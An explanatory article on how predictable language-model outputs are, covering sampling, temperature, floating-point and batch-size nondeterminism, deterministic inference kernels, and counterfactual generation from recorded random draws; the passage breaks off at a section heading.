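# Can the Behaviour of a Neural Network Be Predicted?

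## How a language model produces text and what it means to predict it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations. The numbers that govern those operations, called weights, come from training on data rather than from a programmer. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, as do software agents that write code, search databases or handle refund requests. The people who build, buy and regulate these systems want to predict what they will do and explain afterwards why they did it.

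Two features make prediction hard. The software around the network usually picks each piece of text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. The network also computes with internal patterns of numbers that emerged in training without anyone designing them. How far either feature limits prediction depends on what one is trying to predict and what one already knows, and is difficult to state precisely without some understanding of how the model works.

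### From the prompt to a set of scores

The prompt is the text that a user gives a model. Before the network processes it, a small program splits it into tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. Every model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of entries.

*The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025) describes a language model as a function that takes the text so far and returns a probability for every possible next token. The network does not choose which token comes next. Kontorovich imagines a page of a Harry Potter novel that breaks off after the words "how to", with probabilities of about 20% for "destroy", 7% for "find" and 0.003% for "sandwich".

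*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents vary from run to run, describes the steps inside that function. A forward pass is one run of the network, from the text so far to a score for every possible next token. The network represents each token position as a list of numbers (a vector), then revises those vectors layer by layer. An operation called attention lets each position draw on earlier positions, in proportion to how well they match. In the tutorial's toy example, the context is the tokens "refund", "order" and "please", and the last position puts 30.9% of its weight on "refund", 44.0% on "order" and 25.1% on itself. After many such steps, the vector at the last position, h, can reflect all the text so far.

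The network then compares h with a learned vector wᵢ for each token i in the vocabulary. The token's raw score, called its logit, is zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ, where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, and bᵢ is a learned constant. After training, wᵢ and bᵢ are fixed, but h changes with the context, so the same token can score high in one sentence and low in another.

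The forward pass gives the same logits whenever the tokens, weights and numerical conditions are the same, because it involves no random choices. Some training methods switch off parts of a network at random, but engineers disable this when the model is in use. Rounding errors can make the numerical conditions harder to match than one would expect.

### From scores to a token

A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

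pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here T is the temperature, a setting outside the network, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a model has only three tokens, "blue", "purple" and "green", and has to complete the sentence "My favourite colour is". The forward pass gives them logits of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Changing the temperature changes these probabilities but not the logits.

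| Temperature | "blue" (logit 2) | "purple" (logit 1) | "green" (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The odds between two tokens equal the exponential of the gap between their logits divided by the temperature. A gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 at a temperature of 1, about 7.4 to 1 at 0.5, and about 22,000 to 1 at 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of choosing the token with the highest logit approaches 1. At exactly zero, the formula would require dividing by zero, so the software treats that setting as a special case and takes the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding. Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but always taking the most probable next token can make a text repetitive.

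Many systems also trim the list of candidates before choosing. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities. With k = 2 in the example, "green" is removed, and the probabilities of "blue" and "purple" rise to 0.731 and 0.269. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If p is 0.9, it keeps "blue" and "purple", which together reach 0.910. If p is 0.6, it keeps only "blue". Both methods make some texts impossible, whereas temperature alone only makes them rare.

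The computer then samples a token, which means it picks one at random according to the probabilities. The probabilities can be laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1. At a temperature of 1, "blue" covers 0 to 0.665, "purple" covers 0.665 to 0.910, and "green" covers the rest. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose section contains it, so a draw of 0.70 gives "purple".

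Users of commercial models cannot always choose these settings. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k and ignores any values users send. A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* posted an error message from a GPT-5 model that rejected a temperature of 0.1 and accepted only the default of 1. The provider may still be able to run such models with greedy decoding, but customers cannot request it.

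### How small uncertainties multiply

The software adds the chosen token to the text and feeds the longer text back into the network. The cycle repeats until the model produces a special token that ends the answer. Because each token becomes part of the input for the next, choosing a different token at one step changes the probabilities for all later tokens.

A language model chooses each token from a finite list, but the number of possible texts grows very quickly with length. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of only 20 tokens. Most of these are gibberish with a negligible probability. Even a long text made of nearly certain tokens is improbable as a whole, because its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If a text has 100 tokens and each is 95% likely, the probability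 of that exact text is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Kontorovich similarly calculates that a mathematical proof of 1,000 steps, each independently correct 99% of the time, is entirely correct about 0.004% of the time.

Recent models also write more text than they show. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes a model whose "thinking", the working text it writes on the way to its answer, is always on. By default, the customer receives the thinking blocks empty. Predicting the visible answer token by token would require accounting for this hidden text too, since the answer builds on it.

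### Where the randomness comes from

Computers usually make the draws with a pseudo-random number generator rather than a physical source of chance. The generator is a deterministic algorithm that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that pass for random in practice. Beckers (2025) explains in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that the seed may come from the time the program runs or from a value in the source code. Anyone who knows the seed and the algorithm can work out every draw in advance.

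A sampled text can therefore be repeatable. Hydari and Iqbal provide a short program that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small early language model, and gives each its own random number generator with the same seed. Each copy samples 40 tokens at a temperature of 0.8, choosing each time from the 50 most likely tokens. On an ordinary processor with matching software, the two texts should be identical.

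The seed fixes the sequence of draws, but not which draw goes with which token. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) looks at how the rest of an answer would have gone if one word had been different. The paper points out that reusing the seed is not enough, because the part of the answer that is kept becomes part of the input. This changes the number of input tokens, so the draws no longer line up with the tokens they produced the first time.

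### Why the weights do not reveal the behaviour

The vectors inside the network are its learned representations, patterns of numbers that encode something about its input or its coming output. An engineer with access to a model can print every weight, and could in principle carry out the whole forward pass by hand, but cannot tell just from reading the weights what the model will do. *Chaos in reason* (2026) notes that language models come from large-scale statistical optimisation and run without explicit symbolic rules. No line in the file tells the model to decline a certain kind of request. A single weight may play a part in answers on thousands of unrelated subjects, and its effect in each case depends on the numbers it multiplies, which depend on the prompt and all the earlier layers. The engineer also cannot assume that a small change to the weights has a small effect. *Why are LLMs'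 abilities emergent?* (2025) warns that a seemingly negligible change to one weight can alter the behaviour of the entire network. Most small changes must be harmless, since developers routinely round weights to far fewer digits to save memory and the models keep working, but engineers cannot tell from the file which changes are the exceptions. In practice they run the network and observe it, or use methods for reading the representations.

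### Three targets of prediction

"Predicting the output" can mean predicting the exact text, the output distribution, or whether the output has some property. These differ greatly in difficulty, and an argument that one is infeasible may not apply to the others.

The exact text is the hardest thing to predict. It matters when an engineer wants to replay an incident step by step, or to test whether a software update has changed anything at all. When text is sampled, anyone who does not know the random draws has little chance of predicting it exactly, as the calculation with 100 tokens shows, even if they have the model and can compute every probability perfectly.

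A model's output distribution is the probability of every text it could produce in answer to one prompt. Someone with the weights and settings can calculate the probability of any particular text by feeding it through the network and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Nobody can write out the full distribution for an answer of ordinary length, because there are too many possible texts. Someone without the weights has to estimate the distribution by giving the model the same prompt repeatedly. Beckers notes that this is infeasible when there are very many possible outputs, but that it works when there are few sensible answers, as in multiple-choice questions, yes/no questions and problems whose answer is a whole number.

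Most practical questions concern a property of the output, such as whether the model refuses a request, whether its code runs, or whether its answer contains a customer's address. The probability of a property is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that have it, so it can be large even when each text is very unlikely. Suppose that a model could decline a request in 10,000 different wordings, each with a probability of 0.0095%. The exact wording would be very hard to guess, but the probability of a refusal would be 95%. If an engineer runs the prompt 1,000 times and counts 950 refusals, the usual margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points either way. That estimate holds only for that prompt under the same conditions, and even then a forecast that the next answer will be a refusal will be wrong about one time in twenty.

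A forecast is easier to score if software can check the predicted property. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* lists a separate field for a refusal message, and Anthropic's models return "refusal" as the stop reason when a request is declined. It is far harder to check whether an answer is misleading, and a forecast is hard to score if nobody can reliably observe what it predicts.

The properties of a text are not always more stable than its wording. A property that depends on a single close choice between tokens is as uncertain as that choice. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of an agent that writes a database query. In one run the query selects customers whose status is "active", and in another it selects those whose status is "active" or "pending". The two queries differ by a few tokens and return different sets of customers.

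### Determinism and predictability

A system is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever the stated inputs are the same, and much confusion comes from not stating the inputs. A language model at a temperature of 1 is nondeterministic if the prompt is the only stated input, but it may be deterministic if the seed is included too. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a server that returns exactly the same results whenever it receives exactly the same set of requests from all its users. Other users' requests can slightly affect the result of an individual user's request. The server is therefore nondeterministic for an individual user, who doesn't know the other requests, but deterministic for someone who controls them all.

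Whether a system is predictable also depends on what someone knows and can calculate. The pseudo-random number generator is deterministic, but it is designed to be unpredictable to anyone without the seed. Chaotic systems also follow fixed laws, but small errors in measuring their starting state grow so fast that long forecasts fail. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found this in weather models and named it the butterfly effect. Something comparable can happen when networks learn. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (Ly and Gong, 2025) reports experiments that trained networks on ordinary processors, where the computation is deterministic. Two runs that began from slightly different weights could still end in different places, and bringing the starting points closer together made almost no difference to how often this happened. The experiments concern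 training rather than the writing of text, but they show that removing the randomness from a system does not by itself make its outcome predictable.

Totals can also be predictable when single outcomes are not. Beckers gives the example of a token, "love", with a probability of 0.01. Without knowing the random draws, nobody can say whether it will come up next, but in a million tries it will come up about 10,000 times, and a count more than 300 above or below that would be surprising. Insurers and casinos rely on this kind of regularity. A company that answers a million customers a month may also find reliable odds more useful than a perfect forecast of one conversation.

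One easy way to predict a deterministic system is to run a copy first. If the weights, prompt, settings, seed and numerical conditions all match, the copy produces the answer in advance. But this takes as much computation as the original run and gives no general rule about other prompts. It is also of little use when the answer depends on something that has not happened yet, such as a customer's reply or what a web page will contain next week.

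### Causes, interventions and counterfactuals

Explaining an output requires a few terms from the study of causation. In the three-colour example, if the prompt is fixed, the temperature and the number drawn between 0 and 1 determine which single token appears. Both are causes of the token, because changing one while leaving the other alone can change the result. Researchers call the draw a noise variable because it carries all the randomness. The rule that takes the temperature and the draw and returns a token is a very small structural causal model, which is a set of equations that determine each variable from its causes, with any randomness placed in separate noise variables.

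An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value to see what changes downstream. If an engineer lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.5 and runs the model again with a new random draw, the probability of "blue" is 0.867. An intervention can also change the text. Chatzi and colleagues describe a model that has answered "blue" to a question about its favourite colour. They replace "blue" with "purple" in the unfinished answer and let the model continue.

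A counterfactual concerns one particular occasion. Suppose that the model produced "purple" at temperature 1 with a draw of 0.70. At temperature 0.5, "blue" occupies the line from 0 to 0.867, so the same draw would certainly have given "blue". If nobody recorded the draw, we can infer from "purple" only that it lay between 0.665 and 0.910. At the lower temperature, draws in that range up to 0.867 would have given "blue", and the rest would still have given "purple". With the tokens in this order on the line, the probability that "blue" would have appeared is about 82%, compared with 86.7% for a fresh run at temperature 0.5, because the counterfactual takes into account that the model produced "purple" at temperature 1.

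All of this assumes that the draw would have stayed the same if the temperature had been different. That assumption seems natural for a computer with a seed but odd for a process that is itself random, and two of the four main views about how far one can predict and explain a language model's behaviour differ on it. The first view is that variation in outputs is an engineering fault, which better software for running the models can remove. The second, built into the method of Chatzi and colleagues, is that a model is deterministic once someone has recorded its random draws, so a question about what it would have written on a past occasion has a definite answer. Beckers argues for a third view, that a model is best understood as a nondeterministic causal process, in which the same causes can lead to different outputs and the full answer to such a question may be a set of probabilities. The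 fourth is that some unpredictability will remain whatever engineers repair or record. Its defenders include Ly and Gong, on the training of networks, and Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, on models already in use.

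## The view that variation in outputs is an engineering fault

A language model at a temperature of zero should always give the same answer to the same prompt, because greedy decoding involves no random draw. But the answers often differ, both on commercial services and on hardware that the user controls. In the September 2025 article from Thinking Machines, Horace He treats this as a fault that engineers can trace and repair. He rejects as "defeatism" the attitude of many engineers, who tolerate small numerical differences because language models are probabilistic anyway.

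On this view, the fault is the variation that remains when the prompt, the settings and any seed are the same. Variation from sampling doesn't count, because someone who sets the temperature to 1 has asked for it. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that engineers can make large models repeatable to the last bit and that no fundamental limit prevents this, though others hold that some of the remaining variation is useful or impossible to remove.

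### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent for the size. Thinking Machines illustrates this with a format that keeps three significant digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but the format stores it as 1250.

This rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. Suppose a = 1230, b = 4 and c = 4, and each result is rounded to three significant digits. Adding a and b first gives 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding c then gives 1230 again. Adding b and c first gives 8, and 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240. Exact addition is associative, meaning that (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c), but floating-point addition is not. Thinking Machines added eight numbers whose exact sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102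 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

A forward pass consists largely of long sums, and the dot product behind a single logit can have thousands of terms. If the software adds the same terms in a different order, the last digits of the logits can change. This does not affect greedy decoding when one token's logit is far higher than the rest, but when the top two are almost equal, it can change which token is chosen, and the model then continues a different text.

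### How other people's requests change an answer

Language models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are chips with many cores that work in parallel. A small program called a kernel carries out each operation, such as multiplying two matrices, and divides the work among the cores. A common explanation for varying answers is that each core adds its part to a running total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on tiny differences in timing.

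Thinking Machines argues that this is not what happens in language models. Some kernels do let the cores race, but a typical forward pass uses none of them, because engineers have found ways to avoid the race without losing much speed. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was the same every time, down to the last bit. Among the exceptions is vLLM, a popular open-source program that serves models, when it runs LoRA adapters, small add-ons that fit a model to a particular task. According to its documentation page *Batch Invariance*, vLLM has to replace racing additions with a fixed order in that case. But answers also vary on systems without any such race.

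On this view, outputs vary mainly because of batching. A server processes many users' requests together to avoid leaving the GPU partly idle, and its kernels divide the work differently for batches of different sizes. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a GPU with two cores that has to add up a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If that row is the only one, the kernel splits it between the cores and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four rows, each core can take whole rows, and the kernel computes ((a + b) + c) + d. The two results can differ in their last digits.

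Horace He of Thinking Machines showed the same effect in an actual matrix multiplication. He multiplied one row by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. Each entry in the result was a sum of 4,096 products, each potentially as large as a million, and the two results for that row differed by up to 1,669. Repeating the test gives the same discrepancy, so the computation is deterministic, but its result depends on the batch size.

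The batch size depends on how many people are using the server at that moment, so a server that is deterministic as a whole can seem random to one user. Other users' requests affect the answer only by changing how the kernels group the additions. Thinking Machines expects the same effect on servers that use processors other than GPUs.

### Fixing the order

The fix is to make every kernel batch-invariant, so that a request gets bit-for-bit the same result whatever else is in the batch. Most operations in a forward pass handle each number separately and are already batch-invariant. Thinking Machines had to rewrite the three that add up many numbers: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention.

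Normalisation rescales each vector according to the average of its squared entries. The usual kernel assigns each vector to one core, which adds up the squares in a fixed order. A small batch has fewer vectors than cores, so a fast kernel splits each vector among several cores, which changes the order of addition. The simplest remedy is to keep each vector on one core, which leaves some cores idle.

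Matrix multiplication takes most of the computing time. The kernel cuts the output into rectangular tiles and assigns them to cores. For small batches, fast kernels may split the long sums inside each tile, or switch to a hardware instruction that adds in a different internal order. Thinking Machines compiles one configuration and uses it for every batch size, which is about 20% slower than using the chip maker NVIDIA's standard library.

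Attention is the hardest of the three because it also sums across the tokens in the text. A server keeps the vectors for earlier tokens in a cache, and it may process a long prompt all at once or in pieces. Suppose the kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens. It needs four blocks for 128 tokens if none are cached. If 80 are already cached and the kernel handles cached and new tokens separately, it needs three blocks for the 80 and two for the other 48, which changes how the sums are grouped. The new version of the kernel puts the vectors for all the tokens in the cache before it starts adding.

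Long texts in small batches pose another problem, because fast attention kernels split each text among the GPU's cores in as many pieces as will keep the GPU busy. Thinking Machines fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number, so a text of 1,000 tokens is always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is.

### The experiment with 1,000 completions

Thinking Machines measured the effect by asking Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The standard software produced 80 different texts. They were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. At the 103rd token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The answers diverged further after that, and the most common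 text appeared only 78 times. Someone who knew the model, the prompt and every setting, and guessed the most common text, would have been right less than 8% of the time.

With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same. This is strong evidence for the diagnosis, since changing the order of addition was enough to remove all the variation, but it comes from a single prompt, model and system.

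The repair made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the standard version of vLLM took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and one with a better attention kernel took 42 seconds, 61.5% longer than the standard version. SGLang, another serving program, soon adopted the kernels, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35%.

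Both programs also let users set a seed for each request, so that sampled answers can be repeatable too. The seed fixes only the random draws, and repeating a sampled text also requires the same probabilities. In the earlier example with three colours, "blue" covers the line from 0 to 0.665. If a different batch size moved that boundary to 0.664, a draw of 0.6645 would give "purple" instead.

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, tested how far texts drift apart after their first difference. They ran 350 requests one at a time on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and then ran them again on a busy server. The two versions of a text usually matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but most then diverged almost immediately. Token changes are therefore rare, but one is enough to change the rest of a long answer.

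### Number formats and hardware

A few months before the Thinking Machines article, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had approached the same problem differently in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. They ran four models with greedy decoding in three number formats, each under twelve configurations that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits per number, but BF16, the usual choice for running language models, keeps fewer significant digits. FP32 uses 32 bits and is far more precise.

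One of the tests was AIME'24, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. The table gives the standard deviation, in percentage points, of each model's accuracy across the twelve configurations. The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which write long workings before they answer.

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
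| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

With a standard deviation of 9.15 points over twelve runs, the best and worst scores must be at least 17 points apart. A reader comparing two models could easily mistake that gap for a difference in ability. The variation looks worse because the test is so small that each problem is worth 3.3 points. On the 500-problem MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was only 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32. The text of its answers varied far more than its scores. Over 90% of its MATH500 answers differed somewhere between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

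Yuan and colleagues also give an example in which the most likely next word differed between configurations. In one configuration, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. Reasoning models often have candidates this close, and there are many points in their long workings where the output can diverge.

The two accounts agree about rounding and close calls, but differ about what changes the order of addition. Yuan and colleagues write that the order depends on how the GPU schedules its parallel threads of work. Thinking Machines quotes a passage from their paper, without naming the paper, as an example of the explanation it rejects. The experiment with twelve configurations cannot show which account is right, because it does not repeat runs under identical conditions. Its results fit the Thinking Machines account well, since the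 three things it varied (batch size, GPU type and number of GPUs) can all change how kernels group their sums without any race between cores.

Yuan and colleagues reduce the rounding errors with a method called LayerCast, which stores most of the weights in 16 bits but computes in 32. It uses 34% less memory than doing everything in 32 bits and keeps the share of diverging answers below 3.4%. The order of addition can still change, so the model's choice between two tokens with nearly equal scores can change too. Batch-invariant kernels remove the effect of the batch completely, even in 16 bits, but two types of GPU can still produce different outputs.

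Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, combine the two ideas. They tested LayerCast's arithmetic on seven matrix multiplications and three types of NVIDIA GPU. None of the seven gave identical bits on all three, although the differences were about 10,000 times smaller than the rounding noise of BF16. They then wrote kernels that compute in 32 bits, always add in the same order, and use only instructions whose results an international standard specifies exactly. With these kernels, all seven multiplications gave identical bits on all three GPUs. The guarantee covers the matrix multiplications, which make up most of the computation, but not attention or normalisation. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) deals with the number of GPUs similarly,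 using one fixed tree of additions however many GPUs share the work.

Cooper and colleagues also found a source of variation unrelated to arithmetic. The software that prepares prompts for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so when a series of tests ran past midnight, supposedly identical prompts contained different tokens. Up to 37.6% of them appeared to diverge between GPUs in comparisons that otherwise showed no divergence, which could have been mistaken for an effect of the hardware.

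### Which tokens are at risk

Most studies compare finished texts, but Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, looked at the probabilities used to generate them. They ran four models with 8 to 12 billion weights on four types of chip, one of them from Huawei. They batched each test question with randomly chosen others, repeated every setting 50 times, and recorded how much the probability of each leading token varied.

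About 90% of these probabilities moved by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% moved by as much as 5%. The large movements were in probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, while those of almost certain or almost impossible tokens hardly moved at all. The pattern was much the same for every model and chip, and for versions of one model with 270 million to 12 billion weights.

The softmax function explains this pattern. Fu and colleagues found that rounding disturbs the logits by similar amounts whatever the probability of the token. With only two possible tokens, a small change in the gap between their logits changes the first token's probability, p, by about p(1 − p) times as much. Raising the first token's logit by 0.1 would therefore raise a probability of 50% to 52.5%, but would raise 99% only to 99.1%.

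A model's sensitivity to rounding therefore depends mainly on how often its leading candidates for the next token are almost equally probable, and on the length of its outputs. Fu and colleagues suggest that engineers could estimate the risk from the probabilities in a single run, without repeating it dozens of times. The advice on batch size is less clear. Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches (sizes 2 to 16, on a single GPU), but Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller batches (sizes 8 to 32, on two or four GPUs), so neither finding gives a general rule.

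### Bringing down the cost

By 2026 the dispute was more about how much repeatability would slow models down than about whether engineers could achieve it. Gond and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington found that SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24% to 36% on large sets of requests. The loss could be greater when only some requests needed repeatable answers. A server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, all of them had to use the slower deterministic kernels, and output fell to 415 tokens a second.

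Their alternative, LLM-42, generates a stretch of text with the fast kernels, then checks it by running the same tokens through the model again in a batch of fixed size, so that the order of addition is always the same. If the check produces the same tokens, the server releases them. Otherwise it keeps the text before the first mismatch, takes the next token from the check and continues from there. Mismatches are rare, so the server recomputed only about 11% of its tokens in the worst of eight workloads and less than 3% in most of the others. Only requests that need repeatable answers go through the check. With one such request among 11, the server produced 911 tokens a second.

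Zhao and colleagues avoid the check by fixing the batch size. Most fast kernels give a request the same result at any position in the batch if the batch size doesn't change. Their system, CoRun, therefore processes each prompt separately, then generates the answers in batches of 256 places, filling empty places with dummy tokens. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The method suits a busy server, because with only one active request it was slower than the batch-invariant mode when the batch had more than 64 places. *BlockLock* (November 2026) also uses standard kernels with a fixed batch size, and it does not guarantee the same result if that size changes.

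Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe the fastest method so far in *DETENT*. They point out that many fast kernels are batch-invariant by themselves, and that the variation arises when the serving program uses the batch to choose a kernel. Their system analyses the code that makes this choice and finds the smallest set of values to hold constant. For attention in Llama 3.1 70B, the choice involves 8,076 intermediate values, and fixing three of them is enough. Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. These figures depend on tuning the system for the expected traffic. In one test, settings tuned for a different kind of traffic made it about four times slower.

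Xin and colleagues also measured how much the fault matters to someone who only wants the right answer. They gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to two models on the standard version of SGLang, at three levels of load. Varying the load changed the wording of 790 answers from one model and 484 from the other, but it changed the final result on only 33 and 16 problems respectively.

Training is another reason to want repeatability. In reinforcement learning, one program runs the model to generate answers, and another recomputes the answers' probabilities to adjust the weights. If the two programs round differently, the adjustments are slightly wrong. In one experiment by Xin and colleagues, this mismatch made a training run collapse, while a run with identical arithmetic stayed stable. Thinking Machines saw a similar collapse, but found that a statistical correction for the mismatch could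 prevent it without making the arithmetic identical.

### What counts as deterministic

A server varies more than the batch. It may read a long prompt in pieces of different sizes, reuse stored results from an earlier conversation, or delete them and compute them again. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) argue that a definition of determinism has to cover the whole system. They define a system as deterministic if the same model, deployment, prompt and starting state of the random number generator always give the same logits, bit for bit, at every position in the answer, regardless of how the server schedules the work.

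Qin and colleagues then tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, each with two different attention kernels. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four combinations passed every test. The fourth, in SGLang, failed a test in which they compared the logits computed while the model was writing a text with those computed when it read the same text back. Only 3 of 384 pairs matched. On Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, all four combinations failed some comparisons in every category, including the basic one of changing the batch.

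Qin and colleagues traced some of these failures to specific causes. One attention kernel uses the length of the longest text in the batch to determine whether it must restrict attention to a window of recent tokens. The result also affects how the kernel divides its work, so one user's long prompt can alter the arithmetic for another user's short one.

SGLang's documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, describes the program's mode as fully deterministic, which these results contradict if the phrase means what Qin and colleagues mean by it. vLLM's developers are more careful. In late 2026 their documentation still labels the mode as beta and lists the models on which they have validated it, which do not include Gemma 3. The tests were also severe, since they used random tokens and prompt lengths chosen to make the software likely to change its behaviour, and compared logits, which can differ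 without changing a single word. Qin and colleagues say that a mismatch need not be a bug. Xin and colleagues found a more practical problem in SGLang's mode, where texts sampled with a fixed seed changed whenever another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p sampling.

Qin and colleagues built a system, Vosti, to meet their definition, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. They also proved that, on a single GPU, neither scheduling nor reusing stored results can change the logits, assuming the compiler and the GPU behave as specified. In a test that imitated coding agents, Vosti was faster than vLLM's batch-invariant modes but slower than SGLang's deterministic ones.

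All of these repairs are for models that write text. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) finds that the output of image models also depends on the batch, so a fixed seed does not guarantee the same image. It identifies no equivalent repair that anyone has evaluated.

### Repeating an answer and knowing it in advance

The engineers have shown that much of what looks like randomness at temperature zero comes from overlooked inputs, such as the number of other requests or the type of GPU. They can get the same text from the same prompt by holding those inputs fixed, but only under narrow conditions. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes in hardware, kernel version, number format and how work is divided among GPUs. Detent's guarantee holds only within one deployment with one set of tuned values.

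None of this lets anyone predict an answer without running the model. The batch-invariant kernels made 1,000 answers about Feynman identical, but nobody could use them to predict whether those answers would contain "Queens" or "New York City". Adding a comma to the prompt makes it a new input, and batch invariance implies nothing about how similar the new answer will be.

Fixing the order of addition selects one of several equally legitimate ways of rounding, not the right answer. Xin and colleagues tuned Detent separately for light and heavy traffic. Each version repeated its own text exactly, but the two could give different texts for the same problem. Qin and colleagues point out that even a system that always returned zeros would satisfy their definition of determinism.

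Repeatability can hide how close a model was to writing something else. Thinking Machines could tell from the split of 992 to 8 that the model was close to undecided between two ways of naming Feynman's birthplace. After the repair, a user who asks 1,000 times sees the same words every time and may take them for a settled answer. To find out how close the choice was, an engineer has to look at the probabilities behind the text or sample from them.

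## The view that a model is deterministic once its random draws are recorded

A repeatable server can produce the same text twice, but many questions about a past answer are about what would have happened if something had been different. A job applicant may want to know whether a model would have written the same assessment if the CV had carried another name. If the model runs again with the new name, some differences in the assessment may come from new random draws rather than from the name. Isolating the effect of the name requires reusing the original draws.

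Chatzi and colleagues argue that ordinary language models cannot answer such questions because they do not record how each token was drawn. Once the software records the draws, the rest of the process is a fixed function of the text, so each question has a single answer.

### A causal model of writing

Their structural causal model splits each step in two. The network, f_D, turns the text so far, Sᵢ₋₁, into a probability for every possible next token, Dᵢ. A separate function, f_T, takes those probabilities and some noise, Uᵢ, and returns a token, Tᵢ, which joins the text:

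Dᵢ = f_D(Sᵢ₋₁)

Tᵢ = f_T(Dᵢ, Uᵢ)

Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ followed by Tᵢ

The weights determine f_D and the sampling software determines f_T. The noise does not depend on the prompt, so it makes sense to keep the noise while changing the prompt.

Suppose someone wants to know how an answer would have continued with a different fifth token. The program keeps the first four tokens and replaces the fifth. For each later token, it runs the network on the changed text and combines the new probabilities with the noise it originally used at that position. It makes no new draws, so only one continuation is possible, provided rounding differences do not alter the probabilities.

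Chatzi and colleagues save the internal state of the random number generator at every step and restore it when needed, because restarting from the original seed would misalign the draws. The state takes little memory because it is a short list of integers, whereas the noise can include a separate number for every token in the vocabulary.

A record of the draws is not enough without the rule f_T. Many rules produce the same probabilities but choose different tokens when the probabilities change. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, point out that two causal models can agree about the results of every intervention and still disagree about counterfactuals. Observing or experimenting with the outputs cannot show which model is right, so someone has to specify the rule.

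### The Gumbel-max rule

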